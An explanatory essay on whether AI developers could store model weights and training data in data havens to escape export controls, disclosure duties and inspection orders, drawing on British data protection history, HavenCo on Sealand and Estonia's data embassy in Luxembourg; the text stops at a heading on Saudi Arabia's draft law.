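# Data havens and frontier AI: can model weights and training data be moved beyond the reach of the law?

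## What a data haven is and what an AI developer could put in one

A data haven is a country, territory or network where people can hold data free of the legal duties that apply to it elsewhere. The name comes from "tax haven", and Froomkin (1997), in *The Internet As A Source Of Regulatory Arbitrage*, made the comparison outright: a data haven is the information equivalent, a nation that offers to warehouse data for outsiders. The worry is older than the public internet. In 1978 a British government committee feared that personal data would drain away to countries with weak protection, and that Britain might become one of them. The legal sense of the phrase reached a wide public only around 2000, according to World Wide Words' *Data haven*, a short history of the term, thanks to Neal Stephenson's novel *Cryptonomicon* and a plan to put servers on a wartime fort in the North Sea. (The phrase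 also has an innocent meaning, a safe site for a firm's encrypted backups.)

The developer of a large artificial intelligence (AI) model owns the trained model and the material used to train it, and governments increasingly want to control or examine both. These are computer files, so they can be stored in any country. The committee's question about personal data therefore applies here too. Could a developer store these files where a law it wants to avoid does not apply, and would it gain anything by doing so?

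Anyone who uses a haven is practising jurisdictional arbitrage, which means choosing where to put an activity or asset so that a more convenient law applies to it. This is worthwhile only when the benefit outweighs the burden of switching. Froomkin, who calls it regulatory arbitrage, points out that the more convenient law may be the stricter one. For example, a customer may prefer a foreign market because it protects consumers better.

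According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), OpenAI has warned that regulatory arbitrage will drive AI development to countries with minimal oversight, and the company told a British consultation on copyright that developers make strategic decisions about where to train. A company lobbying against a rule has a motive to say this, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do. But an essay in Lawfare, a law and national security publication with less at stake, predicts something similar. It compares AI with offshore finance and expects lawyers and consultants to exploit differences between countries' laws. The law article *AI regulation* models regulation as a game in which a government sets rules, companies comply or evade, and the government then either tolerates some evasion or extends its rules across borders. The possible outcomes range from no regulation to companies leaving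 the country, and the model alone is not enough to predict which will occur.

### Three kinds of haven

Some places become havens because their authorities do little to enforce the law and seldom extradite people. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, counts Ireland among them for data protection, citing a regulator that took two years to fine Twitter $450,000. Other places try to give stored data strong legal protection, as Iceland's parliament did in 2010 when it backed a plan to make the country a refuge for journalists and leakers. Some havens are networks that protect data by technical means, regardless of the law. Freenet, for example, scatters encrypted pieces of each file across its users' computers.

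A haven based on weak enforcement or strong legal protection lasts only as long as the host state keeps to its policy. A network such as Freenet doesn't need any state's consent, but it does need people to run its machines, and they are subject to the law where they live. Froomkin's example is the anonymous remailer, a computer that strips the sender's name from an email and passes the message on. If a message goes through several remailers, each removing one layer of encryption, no single operator can connect the sender to the text. But the recipient can usually identify the last operator, and a state could deter most operators within its reach by making them liable for what they forward.

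Froomkin also explains how a haven would undermine other countries' laws. Its customers could store information there that is illegal to store at home, and cross-index it on a large scale. Firms in the haven could then sell the results, or services built on them, to companies elsewhere that are not allowed to compile such data themselves. This last step is the most relevant to AI, because a developer could keep a model in a haven and sell its answers over the internet to customers in the country whose rules the developer wanted to avoid. Froomkin doubted that a treaty would help unless its members were willing to punish outsiders severely, for instance by cutting off their telecommunications.

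### Weights, training data and how long they take to copy

During training, a computer adjusts a very large set of numbers until calculations with them give good predictions. A language model predicts the next token, which is a short word or part of a longer one. The finished numbers are the model weights, also called parameters. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes them as the final parameters that encode what a system has learned. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model or train it further for their own purposes.

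*Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, gives a realistic example of a model's size, 1.04 trillion parameters. The model uses only about 32 billion of them for any one token, but different tokens use different ones, so a working copy has to include them all. At one byte (eight bits) per parameter, a trillion parameters make a file of about one terabyte (TB), or 8 trillion bits. A connection carrying 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) a second can transfer that in about 13 minutes. Developers can also store each parameter at lower precision, using fewer bits. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot's 2026 description of a larger model, lists 2.8 trillion parameters stored at four bits each. That model has nearly three times as many parameters, but its file is only about 1.4 TB and takes about five minutes longer to transfer.

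A training corpus, the text, images or other data on which a developer trains a model, is much bigger than the model's weights. Moonshot used 15.5 trillion tokens for Kimi K2. At about four bytes a token, 15 trillion tokens take up 60 TB, which the same connection carries in about 13 hours. The 60 TB estimate may be somewhat high, since Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a public corpus of 15 trillion tokens taken from 96 snapshots of the web, occupies 44 TB, which would take about ten hours. Both times assume that the connection runs at full speed throughout, but a slower one would make little difference, and 60 TB also fits on a few hard disks in a suitcase.

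The weights are the developer's asset because customers pay to use them. The model runs without the corpus, so after training the corpus is mainly raw material for the next model and evidence of what the developer trained on. Someone who wants to know whether that included pirated books or medical records will learn far more from the corpus than from the weights, which contain no list of sources. An outsider cannot always rebuild the corpus from the public web. Moonshot, for example, had a language model rewrite part of its text before training on it.

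This arithmetic shows only that copying is easy. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) agrees that people can trivially carry models across borders, but notes that the legality of training or using them may differ on the other side. Running the copy is harder, because the vast majority of countries cannot host frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). Copying also leaves the original in place, so a developer who wants a file out of a court's reach has to delete every copy at home.

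### The duties a developer might want to escape

Export control laws require government permission to send listed goods, software or technology abroad or to share them with foreign persons, even within the country. If an engineer in California gives controlled technology to a colleague on a temporary work visa, American law treats this as a "deemed export". In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, placed worldwide export restrictions on advanced chips and on the weights of closed frontier models, meaning those whose developers do not publish the weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply, but the rule showed that a government could restrict exports of weights much as it restricts exports of chips.

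A disclosure duty is a legal duty to publish or report facts about a model, its training data or its risks. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Few developers disclose much voluntarily. According to Hugging Face, even the developers of Llama 3 and Mixtral, whose weights anyone can download, kept their training data private, and outsiders know very little about how they assembled it.

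An inspection order is an order from a court or regulator to hand over or give access to data, documents or a model. It may go to the developer or to another weight custodian, meaning anyone who holds a copy of the weights, such as a cloud company storing them for the developer.

How much a haven would help depends on which of these duties the developer wants to avoid. Under an export control, sending the weights abroad without permission is itself the offence, so a haven is useful mainly to a developer who trained the model there or got a copy out before the rule began. A disclosure duty covers facts the company knows, so moving the disks abroad doesn't remove the duty, though a developer might escape it if it covered only training done inside the country. A haven seems most useful against inspection orders. To see a file, a court needs either the machine or somebody it can compel to fetch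 the file, and a machine abroad may be out of its reach.

### Legal hooks

Whether distance is enough to escape a state's law depends on the legal hook, which is the connection that lets the state apply its law. The hook may be a place, company, person, market or supplier, and each gives the state different powers.

| Hook | Export control | Disclosure duty | Inspection order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | The state can license whatever leaves its territory | Anyone who trains or runs a model there must report | Officials can search or seize the machines |
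| Company | The state's own firms need permission wherever they work | Head office must report on models held anywhere | A court can order the firm to fetch a file from abroad |
| Person | Staff may not release weights to foreigners, even at home | Executives must answer for the report | A judge can punish a director who refuses |
| Market | Little use | Firms that do not report may not sell | Regulators can demand access as a condition of sale |
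| Supplier | The state can stop sales of chips or computing | Cloud companies must report what large customers do | The cloud company must hand over its copy |

Location is the traditional basis for legal jurisdiction over data, and the only one that moving a file removes directly. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, says that governments commonly rely on this territorial principle. It also describes how a government can claim jurisdiction over data centres abroad when a company from its own country runs them. Both the United States and China have passed laws that compel their companies to answer government requests for data wherever it is stored. A developer who rents space from an American cloud company in a third country has therefore left one legal system but is still connected to that of the United States. The review cautions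 that a government that claims jurisdiction over a data centre does not necessarily gain control of what is inside.

The law's hold on the company could become even stronger. Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, argues that frontier AI rules should apply based on features of the developer, such as its yearly spending on research, rather than features of any one model. Under such a rule, the location of the weights would hardly matter. A developer could escape only by moving the company, and Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the American government could block that with export controls it already has.

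A state can regulate foreign AI developers that serve customers in its market. The EU AI Act's preamble, which *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) quotes, extends the Act to providers established outside the Union if they intend the output to be used inside it, partly to prevent circumvention. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that California's AI laws similarly depend on where the user is, so a firm in London or Tokyo that serves Californians must comply. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that countries with no frontier developer cannot regulate a model's creation, but can influence how companies deploy it and what developers must demonstrate.

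The value of this leverage is disputed. The study of middle powers cites an argument that AI compliance is divisible in a way that compliance with data protection law was not. If so, a developer could offer Europeans a compliant service and carry on as before everywhere else. Even where the leverage works, it relies on the threat of lost sales. A regulator can keep a product off its market, but if the developer would rather lose the sales, the regulator has no way to reach a file stored abroad.

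Suppliers are the least familiar hook. A state with power over them can act against a developer that has no office, staff or customers on its territory. Personal data offers no close parallel, because a database of names and addresses runs on ordinary machines, while the largest models need specialised chips that few firms design, or time on a cloud company's computers. Rhodium Group describes the 2025 rule as the most comprehensive American attempt so far to use the country's dominance, from chips to cloud services, to regulate access to computing power worldwide.

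### Four questions to ask of any attempt

For any attempt to put data beyond the law, we can ask what the owner moved or kept abroad, which legal duty was at stake, what gave the state power to enforce it, and what happened. Froomkin recounts an early internet example. In July 1993 a Canadian judge banned publication of anything about the murder trial of Karla Homolka, to avoid prejudicing the later trial of her former husband. People kept news of the trial on foreign computers and on a mailing list that ran through Finland and later the United States. Canada could enforce the ban against people and computers on its territory. Some universities deleted the online discussion group from their machines, and the authorities prosecuted people who handed out photocopies of foreign articles. The ban held for Canadian newspapers and television but failed online, where readers connected to computers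 in other countries. The government does not seem to have prosecuted anyone for distributing the news electronically.

Canadians apparently ran the mailing list, so Canada also had a basis for jurisdiction over the people involved, but they used a pseudonym and could not be found by ordinary means. A frontier AI developer would be easier to find because it has a registered address, paying customers and a very large computing bill.

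## Britain from 1974 to 1984 and the fear of becoming a data haven

Twenty years before the Canadian judge in Froomkin's example wanted to keep foreign reports out of the country, Sweden had the opposite problem of protecting records about Swedes after they were sent abroad. Its parliament passed the world's first national data protection law, the Data Act, in May 1973, and it took effect in July 1974. Ten years later Britain had a data protection law too, largely because ministers feared what countries like Sweden would do to British business if Britain had none.

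### Sweden's export permission

Under the Swedish Act, anyone who wanted to keep a computer file about people needed a licence from a new regulator, the Data Inspection Board. They also needed the Board's permission before sending the data abroad if there was reason to think that someone would process it by computer there. This rule is in section 11 of the Data Inspection Board of Sweden's *The Data Act 1973* (1973), an English translation of the text as it stood in 1989. The Board could agree only if it expected no "undue encroachment upon personal privacy". Anyone who sent the data without asking risked a fine or up to a year in prison.

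This was in effect an export control on personal data, and the Board needed it because its other powers applied only within Sweden. Its inspectors could enter any premises there where a computer processed personal data, but they could not enter a computer room in London. Jan Freese, the Board's director general, knew that a regulator could learn little by writing letters. According to *The Debate on Trans-Border Data Flows*, a 1978 issue of the computing newsletter EDP Analyzer, the Board once tried to find out what happened to data sent from Sweden to its Nordic neighbours. It sent about 400 requests to organisations in each of two countries and got fewer than 20 replies from each. It sent 15 or 20 requests to organisations in a third country, and some of those that replied did not tell the truth.

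The newsletter describes two cases in which the Board objected to files abroad. The German company Siemens wanted to keep the records of all its employees worldwide in Germany. Swedish trade unions protested that Germany did not yet have a privacy law in force, and the Board refused. Reader's Digest had used public sources to build a mailing list of nearly every household in Sweden and kept it at a computer centre in another country. The Board disliked both the list's size and its location. These cases were apparently exceptions, since the Board had reportedly authorised a good deal of other traffic.

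### A committee worries about its own country

In September 1977 the OECD, an organisation of 24 mostly rich countries, held a symposium in Vienna on data that crosses borders. More than 270 experts from 23 member countries attended, according to the published proceedings, *Transborder Data Flows and the Protection of Privacy* (1979). The speakers included Freese and Sir Norman Lindop, who chaired the British government's Data Protection Committee. Lindop asked whether countries should protect each other's data through reciprocity or harmonisation.

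Some participants feared that differences between national laws would make those laws easy to avoid. EDP Analyzer summarised the fear by saying that protection, "like water, will tend to the lowest level". Companies would store their data in the most permissive countries, and a government might deliberately adopt a permissive law to attract storage and processing business. The newsletter described such data havens as quite practical, because computer networks moved data so easily. People who held this view wanted international cooperation to prevent havens, and warned that without it each country would have to make its own law more restrictive.

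Britain had no data protection law at the time. The Labour government had set up Lindop's committee in 1976 to advise on one, according to Hansard (1978), the official record of Parliament. Lord Elwyn-Jones, a Labour peer, later told the House of Lords that the committee had considered 307 submissions, met 50 times and reported in July 1978 (Hansard, 1983). It had recommended detailed, legally binding codes of practice and an independent authority that could inspect computer systems and carry out spot checks. The government published the report on 5 December 1978 as Cmnd 7341.

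The usual source for the committee's fear that Britain itself might become a data haven is James Michael's New Scientist article of 9 November, published almost four weeks before the report. The fear makes more sense if other countries would retaliate, because a haven otherwise gains business and the people whose privacy suffers are mostly foreigners. British politicians spent the next five years talking about retaliation.

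In September 1978 Adrian Norman published "Project Goldfish", a mock consulting study of whether a company could be set up to sell a wide range of data haven services.

Taken together, the symposium, the British debate and the international agreements that came out of the same period contain four expectations about what happens when countries' data laws differ:

- Data moves to the country with the weakest law.
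- Countries with strict laws block the flow.
- The country with the weak law legislates in order to keep its trade.
- Common rules follow.

This list is a reconstruction from several years of argument among people who disagreed, and nobody in 1978 wrote it down as a list. The idea that a weak state would legislate to save its trade became explicit mainly in Parliament in the early 1980s.

### Did personal data move to Britain?

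There is very little evidence that it did, although hardly anyone was in a position to know. At Vienna nobody could say what kinds of data crossed borders or how much. EDP Analyzer reported the general opinion that international traffic was a very small share of what computer networks carried, and that most of it was economic, financial or administrative. Credit card transactions were an important exception. The personal records that companies sent abroad were mostly those of managers moving to a post in another country, though one participant objected that some multinationals did all their data processing at headquarters.

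A Swedish study found that several thousand Swedish companies were processing their financial data on computers in other countries, through time-sharing services that rented out computer time. Computing work was therefore moving abroad on a large scale, but the companies may have chosen foreign computers because they were cheaper or better. The study gives no reason to think that they were looking for weaker privacy law.

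Some data even left a country with strict secrecy laws, contrary to the haven theory. Donn Parker, an expert on computer crime, pointed out in The New York Times that people in Switzerland were entering Swiss banking data into an American time-sharing service. Swiss law protected those records from subpoena at home, but an American court might be able to demand them. Whoever chose the service had evidently not put legal secrecy first. Two representatives of the US tax authority later visited Parker to hear more, though neither he nor the newsletter knew of any seizure.

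The symposium also found little evidence of harm. When the chairman of one session asked whether anyone had a new case of abuse to report, no one did. The Americans present wanted more study before anyone legislated. This frustrated some of the Europeans, because they regarded privacy as a human right that deserved protection even without proof of harm. *Regulation of Transborder Data Flows under Data Protection and Privacy Law* (Kuner, 2011), a study for the OECD, found that there was still little rigorous research on the effects of restricting data flows.

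Some companies may therefore have quietly used Britain as a haven. But the politicians who wanted a British law had a strong motive to mention any foreign firm that had moved its files to Britain to escape regulation at home, and the leading speakers in the 1983 parliamentary debates talked instead about business that Britain might lose. From what is known, the expectation that data would move to countries with weak laws proved wrong for Britain.

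The expectation that strict countries would block data exports to Britain proved only slightly more accurate. In October 1980 William Whitelaw, Home Secretary in the Conservative government that took office in 1979, listed seven countries whose laws could restrict data links to Britain: Austria, Denmark, France, West Germany, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden. He knew of only two refusals to allow data exports to Britain, both in Sweden in 1974 (Hansard, 1980), and he did not say what the data were. The other six countries had passed their laws after those refusals.

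Lord Belstead, a Home Office minister, told the Lords on 10 June 1980 that the government had no evidence that laws in European Community countries had yet prevented British sources from exchanging data with the Continent (Hansard, 10 June 1980). On 16 June, Whitelaw acknowledged that British firms were worried about foreign restrictions and invited MPs to send him any information about actual effects (Hansard, 16 June 1980).

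The number of refusals probably understates the damage. A Swedish company that expected the Board to refuse could hire a Swedish computer bureau instead, and the British firm that lost the contract might never know. Jill Knight, a Conservative MP, had asked Whitelaw for a law "to enable British firms to undertake data processing services" for customers in the seven countries, which suggests that some firms thought they were already losing work. Still, two known refusals in six years is a very small number compared with the scale of Britain's response.

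### How the pressure worked

The government did nothing for several years. Whitelaw estimated in October 1980 that Lindop's recommendations could cost several million pounds. *Data protection legislation in the United Kingdom* (Warren and Dearnley, 2005) describes how momentum faded between 1979 and 1982 as Labour consulted further and the Conservatives objected to the bureaucracy a data protection authority would bring. Former members of Lindop's committee kept lobbying in private.

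Businesses and MPs meanwhile pressed the commercial case. In March 1980 Paul Dean asked how important data protection was to British companies in their dealings with foreign ones (Hansard, *data banks*, 1980). In November Nicholas Lyell raised what he called the potential threat from other European countries to British companies' use of computer data (Hansard, November 1980). Michael Meacher, a Labour MP, introduced his own bill in January 1982 and quoted the commercial director of Lucas Industries, a large engineering company. The director predicted that unless the government acted on Lindop's report, British industry would be unable to move computer data freely and the balance of payments would "suffer dramatically" (Hansard, 1982). The director was an interested party, and Meacher gave no example of a transfer that Lucas had lost.

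Two international agreements made the threat more credible. One was the OECD Guidelines of September 1980. *The OECD Data Protection Guidelines*, a commentary on them, explains that the OECD had set up an expert group in 1978 under Michael Kirby, an Australian judge, because national privacy laws were taking different forms, which might obstruct the flow of information. Under the Guidelines, which are not binding, members should not restrict the flow of personal data to one another. There are exceptions, including where the receiving country does not yet substantially observe the Guidelines or where re-export would get round the sending country's privacy law.

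The provision on re-export matters because data can travel in stages. Suppose a Swedish company sends its staff records to a computer bureau in London, and the bureau sends them on to a country with no privacy law. Sweden's control over the first transfer then no longer protects the records. Under the Guidelines, members should consider the effect on other countries when they allow re-export, and a member that ignores this gives its partners a recognised reason to stop sending it data. Britain could therefore have lost data traffic merely because it was a convenient route to other countries.

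The other agreement was Convention 108, a treaty of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Community and larger. It opened for signature in January 1981 and binds the countries that ratify it. Under Article 12, a country that has ratified the treaty may not prohibit data transfers to another such country, or require special permission for them, solely to protect privacy. It may still restrict transfers of categories of data that it specially protects, if the other country does not offer equivalent protection, and transfers that only pass through the other country on their way to one outside the treaty. Countries that did not join had no such promise of access.

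Elwyn-Jones told the Lords, according to Hansard, that the convention had "presented a pistol to the Government's head". He said it created a common market in personal data, whose members could lawfully restrict the flow of data to countries outside it. He said industry, trade unions, the computing profession and civil libertarians had formed an unprecedented alliance in favour of a law. He also claimed that no British-based multinational could survive for even a week without information, but the same could be said of any company, and it doesn't show that anyone planned to cut them off.

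By November 1982 thirteen countries had signed the convention, but only Sweden had ratified it, and it needed five ratifications to take effect. It did so in October 1985, after Britain had passed its law. British ministers were responding to exclusion they expected because of a treaty that did not yet bind anyone.

They said this openly. Lord Hailsham, the Lord Chancellor, quoted Kipling to warn that without the bill Britain would have to count itself among the "lesser breeds without the law", to which other countries would restrict their data exports. In the Commons, Whitelaw conceded that few cases of misuse of computerised information had yet been reported in Britain. But he argued that countries with data protection would increasingly act against those without it, and that thousands of jobs depended on international exchanges of data. "We must not allow any excuse for sanctions against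 the United Kingdom," he said (Hansard, April 1983). He added that the government already believed in legislating, but that the risk of sanctions would have compelled it to act even if it had not.

The general election of June 1983 interrupted the bill, and the government reintroduced it. In Hansard for July 1983, Lord Elton, a Home Office minister, said its two purposes were to protect individuals against wrong or misused information on computers and to let Britain ratify the convention, so that the British data processing industry could take part freely in the European market. He said ratification would be a "hallmark of respectability". The bill became the Data Protection Act in July 1984.

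The Act created a public register of people and firms that held personal data on computers, and a registrar to enforce eight general principles. If a firm proposed to send data abroad in a way likely to breach the principles, the registrar could serve a transfer prohibition notice, and defying the notice was an offence. For transfers to other members of the convention, the grounds were narrower and mainly concerned data that the firm meant to send on to a non-member. Britain, itself suspected of being a haven, now had the power to stop data from reaching other havens. Its partners needed it to have that power before they could trust it to control the re-export of their data.

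A Swedish firm needed permission before it sent data abroad, while a British firm could send it unless the registrar intervened. Kuner calls these the two basic starting points for regulating data flows and thinks neither is inherently better, though the permissive approach tends to react too late and the restrictive one tends to be too bureaucratic. Reacting late is a more serious fault when the owner needs to move the file only once. If a company sends payroll data abroad every month, a notice can still stop later transfers, but a developer can copy a set of model weights in a quarter of an hour and does not need to send them again.

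The government also tried to cover firms that hired computers in other countries. As Elton explained, a British company might use a bureau abroad, a foreign company might use a British bureau, and someone abroad might control data in use in Britain. The revised bill contained a clause on its territorial reach so that these arrangements would not become loopholes. At Vienna a speaker from Britain's Computing Services Association had suggested that the law should apply to the "beneficial user", the organisation on whose behalf the work is done, and require only a certificate of good security from the bureau. The association represented the bureaus, so its preference is not surprising. The same choice arises today between regulating an AI developer and regulating the cloud company that stores its weights.

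Britain therefore legislated to keep its trade, as the weak state was expected to, and ministers explicitly gave trade as a reason. The law they passed was closer to the minimum the convention required than to Lindop's plan. It had a single registrar, where Lindop wanted an authority with several members, and it lacked his legally binding codes. Elwyn-Jones doubted that it met even the convention's terms, because it exempted some data about tax and immigration from important safeguards. Whitelaw replied to such critics that the exemptions were much narrower than the convention allowed. Warren and Dearnley conclude that Britain acted grudgingly, and that by 1984 it had lost the lead in data protection policy that its own committees had given it.

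### Was privacy a pretext for protecting trade?

Many Americans at the time, however, saw European privacy laws as a respectable way to keep out foreign services. In their view, American companies dominated the computer industry and European governments wanted to build up their own computer industries. In *Transborder Data Flow*, Grossman (1982) put American exports of computer and communications equipment alone at more than $12 billion a year. Grossman accepted that European concern for privacy was legitimate but also saw "significant nationalistic motives" behind much of the legislation. EDP Analyzer reported that several writers on the Vienna symposium suspected governments of wanting to slow the growth of American time-sharing services in Europe.

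Grossman's best evidence is that several European laws restricted the export of data about companies as well as people, even though companies have no private life to protect. These laws also appeared to let a firm inspect what its competitors' databases held about it, which is much easier to explain as commercial policy than as a privacy measure.

For Britain, though, this evidence concerns the wrong countries. The only known refusals came from Sweden, and the Swedish Act defines personal data as information about an individual. France debated covering companies and decided against it. The Siemens case doesn't fit the theory well either. Swedish trade unions started it, the records concerned employees, and the refusal kept at most a little processing work in Sweden.

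The Reader's Digest case is harder to explain as a matter of privacy. The Board offered to set up a central Swedish mailing list that companies could rent instead, and S. N. McRae, who ran the company's Swedish business, accused it of self-interest. Freese answered that if Reader's Digest could keep a file on the whole population, hundreds or thousands of other companies could do the same, which raised questions of privacy and even national defence. By 1989 the Board was administering an Act that provided for a state file of names and addresses, open to private users as well as public authorities. This lends some support to McRae's accusation, but a regulator worried about privacy might also propose a state list controlled by Swedish law, so the case doesn't settle the matter.

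Sweden's actions after other countries passed privacy laws are a better test of its motives. It stopped requiring permission for data going only to a country that had joined Convention 108, which included Britain after it ratified in 1987. A government that only wanted to protect its industry would have found a new reason to keep the barrier. The exemption didn't help American companies, because the United States had not joined, so it can't refute the suspicion that Europeans were happy to see them inconvenienced. But trade protection is a poor explanation for Sweden's treatment of Britain, though it explains Britain's own decision to legislate much better.

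A British law would satisfy the strict countries if they cared about privacy and remove their pretext if they were looking for one, so ministers did not have to work out which motive was real. Whitelaw's use of the word "excuse" suggests that he had considered the possibility of a pretext.

### Common rules and the Fiat contract

The expected common rules also came, but not in the order the list implies. The OECD Guidelines and the convention came before Britain's Act and were a major reason for it. Countries that already had strict laws agreed on the terms, and Britain, which took part in the negotiations, then changed its law to meet them. By 2011, according to Kuner, more than sixty countries had laws regulating the flow of personal data abroad, most of them largely based on these agreements or later regional ones. Kuner thought a binding worldwide treaty unlikely and questioned how widely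 governments enforced the rules they had.

Joining was worthwhile for Britain because its banks, insurers and multinational companies depended on foreign data. A country without such businesses would have had much less reason to give in. Similarly, with AI, a threat to cut off trade should work better on a host country with a large technology industry than on one with little more than a data centre to rent out.

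A state with strict data protection law could sometimes protect data sent abroad without any change in the other country's law. In 1989 Fiat's French company wanted to send personnel records to the parent company in Turin. Italy had no data protection law, and the French regulator, the CNIL, could have blocked the transfer. It allowed the transfer on condition that Fiat in Italy promised by contract to give the records the protection that French law required. France had no authority over a computer room in Turin, but it could regulate Fiat's business in France, and Fiat valued the transfer enough to accept the terms. The contract also eased the pressure on Italy, which did not pass a general data protection law until 1996.

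## Sealand and the data embassies

Fiat's 1989 contract extended French privacy rules to a computer room in Turin. In 2000, by contrast, a start-up called HavenCo offered customers a computer room where they could escape their own countries' rules. It put its servers on Sealand, a platform that Britain had built in the North Sea during the Second World War to hold anti-aircraft guns. Roy Bates, a pirate radio broadcaster, had occupied the platform in the 1960s and declared it a sovereign principality. More recently, recognised states have begun to host "data embassies", computer rooms whose contents they agree to leave under another state's authority.

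### What HavenCo offered

In *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law*, Grimmelmann (2012) reconstructed HavenCo's history from its business plan, old web pages and its founders' later accounts. The founders, Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, distrusted government control of the internet. They ruled out the Caribbean island of Anguilla, where gambling and pornography were illegal and a court could shut a company down. Sealand attracted them because it claimed the right to make its own laws.

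Sealand's claim to independence was weak. In 1968 an English court acquitted Bates of firearms charges because the platform stood seven miles offshore, and British territorial waters then extended only three. Sealand's supporters treat this as recognition of its independence, but the judge decided only that Parliament had not extended the Firearms Act that far. Britain widened its waters to twelve miles in 1987. When HavenCo opened, both the British and American governments told a reporter that they did not regard Sealand as a state.

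The company expected its typical customer to be a firm that wanted to protect its records from subpoenas. It banned spam, hacking, child pornography and the laundering of drug money, and allowed almost everything else. It advertised armed guards and machine rooms full of nitrogen, which an intruder could enter only with breathing equipment. The company planned network links to several countries in case Britain cut a cable. The founders forecast that revenue could reach $65 million by the end of the third year. They also told investors that in the worst case they would accept British law and run an ordinary British hosting business.

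HavenCo had about ten customers, most of them gambling sites. The nitrogen was a myth, and HavenCo kept visitors out of the leg that supposedly held the servers because there was nothing in it to see. The fibre-optic cable to England came late, and the company running it later went bankrupt in the dot-com crash, which caused a two-month outage. The satellite link that HavenCo used instead carried 128 kilobits a second, about as much as a good home connection at the time. A one-terabyte file of model weights would take about two years to transfer at that speed, although a boat could have carried it out on a disk. Lackey estimated that hosting on Sealand cost ten times as much as comparable hosting on land.

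In 2002 HavenCo was only covering its running costs, though it told a reporter that it was profitable. It also owed the Bates family large payments under an agreement made in the expectation of quick success. That May a Malaysian entrepreneur, Alex Tan, asked to stream films from Sealand, using DVDs he had bought legally and showing each film to one customer at a time. The family refused because they feared the United States would press Britain to act against them. Lackey later complained that HavenCo had faced more restrictions than an American internet provider.

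In November 2002 Sealand agreed to take over HavenCo and restructure its debts. Lackey says that the family broke the agreement within days, shut him out and kept his personal computers, and that he was still owed $220,000. Michael Bates, Roy's son, disputes this and says he too did a lot of work for almost nothing. By 2007 HavenCo's terms of service banned copyright infringement and pornography that was illegal in the European Union. Its website stopped working the following year.

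### Did HavenCo fail for lack of law?

Grimmelmann argues that HavenCo failed because it had too little law to rely on. It wanted to help its customers avoid national laws, but it needed international law to keep Britain off the platform and Sealand's own law to protect it from the Bates family. Sealand's constitution gave the sovereign final authority over everything, and the platform rarely had more than four residents, so there was no independent court or press to restrain him. Lackey couldn't easily sue abroad either, because a foreign court that could enforce a contract against Sealand could also enforce other countries' laws there, so winning would have destroyed the immunity HavenCo was selling.

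This explains well how the business ended, but not why so few customers came in the more than two years before the takeover. Grimmelmann's own evidence suggests that most potential customers were better off obeying the law at home or ignoring it, and an honest court on Sealand would not have changed that. A court at home can still order a company to produce records it keeps on Sealand, and its managers can go to prison for refusing. Gambling sites needed banks and a way to take payments, so they set up companies in ordinary countries and usually rented servers there too. Serious criminals could use a stolen credit card to hire a server anywhere. The Tibetan government in exile, the only client whose identity was publicly confirmed, later used a host in Arkansas, where American free speech law protected it well enough.

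Other scholars blame state power for HavenCo's failure. Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu emphasise governments' control over banks and other intermediaries, while Jonathan Zittrain emphasises internet providers and customers, who remain subject to the law where they live. Fear of American pressure did stop the film service. But no government is known to have cut HavenCo off, and a network company's bankruptcy damaged HavenCo's connections more than any state did. As in Britain in the 1970s, large amounts of data did not move to the place with the weakest law, and this time the stricter countries hardly had to respond.

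A dependable legal order therefore seems necessary for a lasting haven, but it won't attract customers alone. It may also make the host less willing to defy other states. Grimmelmann's example of a sturdier haven is Iceland, which has a police force, an old parliament and public support for protecting journalists. A country like that also has trade and treaties to lose, as Britain had in 1984. An AI developer would want a host with Iceland's courts and Sealand's indifference to its neighbours, but few places are likely to offer both.

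### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

Estonia, by contrast, put data abroad because its government depends on computer records and wanted copies that would survive an attack on the country. e-Estonia (2020), a publication of the state's digital programme, lists ten datasets that Estonia planned to back up in Luxembourg, including court files and the land and population registers.

The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations protects embassies, but it was not clear whether servers in a data centre would count as an embassy. Laura Kask explains in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* that Estonia didn't want to be the first country to test this in court, so it negotiated a treaty.

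Under the *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg* (2017), Luxembourg leases Estonia a dedicated space in a data centre. Luxembourg officials may enter only with the approval of Estonia's representative, which the treaty presumes in a fire or similar emergency. The space and the data are exempt from search and seizure, and the equipment is immune from every form of legal process. The treaty treats the data as Estonian state archives and allows Estonia to encrypt its communications. Estonia must not use the premises for anything incompatible with the agreement's purpose or with international law.

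The treaty also covers what happens if the two countries fall out, which HavenCo's founders had hardly considered. Their business plan listed breach of contract as the only risk from Sealand and called it unlikely because HavenCo would control the island. Under the treaty, if negotiation fails, three arbitrators settle the dispute, and the president of the International Court of Justice can appoint them if the parties don't. Either country can end the agreement with 24 months' notice. Even then, Luxembourg may hand the data and equipment only to Estonia's representative. If it cannot identify one, it must protect the data as it protects its own archives.

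This is much stronger protection than HavenCo could offer, but the data is still subject to Estonian law. The treaty prevents Luxembourg from enforcing its law in the room, but it doesn't stop an Estonian court from ordering an Estonian ministry to produce a record, which the ministry could retrieve over the network. A private company could not claim the immunity, because the treaty protects only data and equipment that belong to the Estonian state.

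Few countries have followed so far. Monaco opened a similar "e-embassy" in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. Davison's *Boom in data embassies predicted as nations combat ‘digital bullseye’ risk* (2026) reports a forecast by the research firm Gartner that at least 15 per cent of nations in volatile regions will have formal data embassy agreements by 2029. The motive is again to keep government running in a crisis. Allan's *Data embassies and sovereign dispersion* (2026) describes a trade-off between keeping data at home (residency) and keeping copies elsewhere for resilience.

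### Saudi Arabia's draft law

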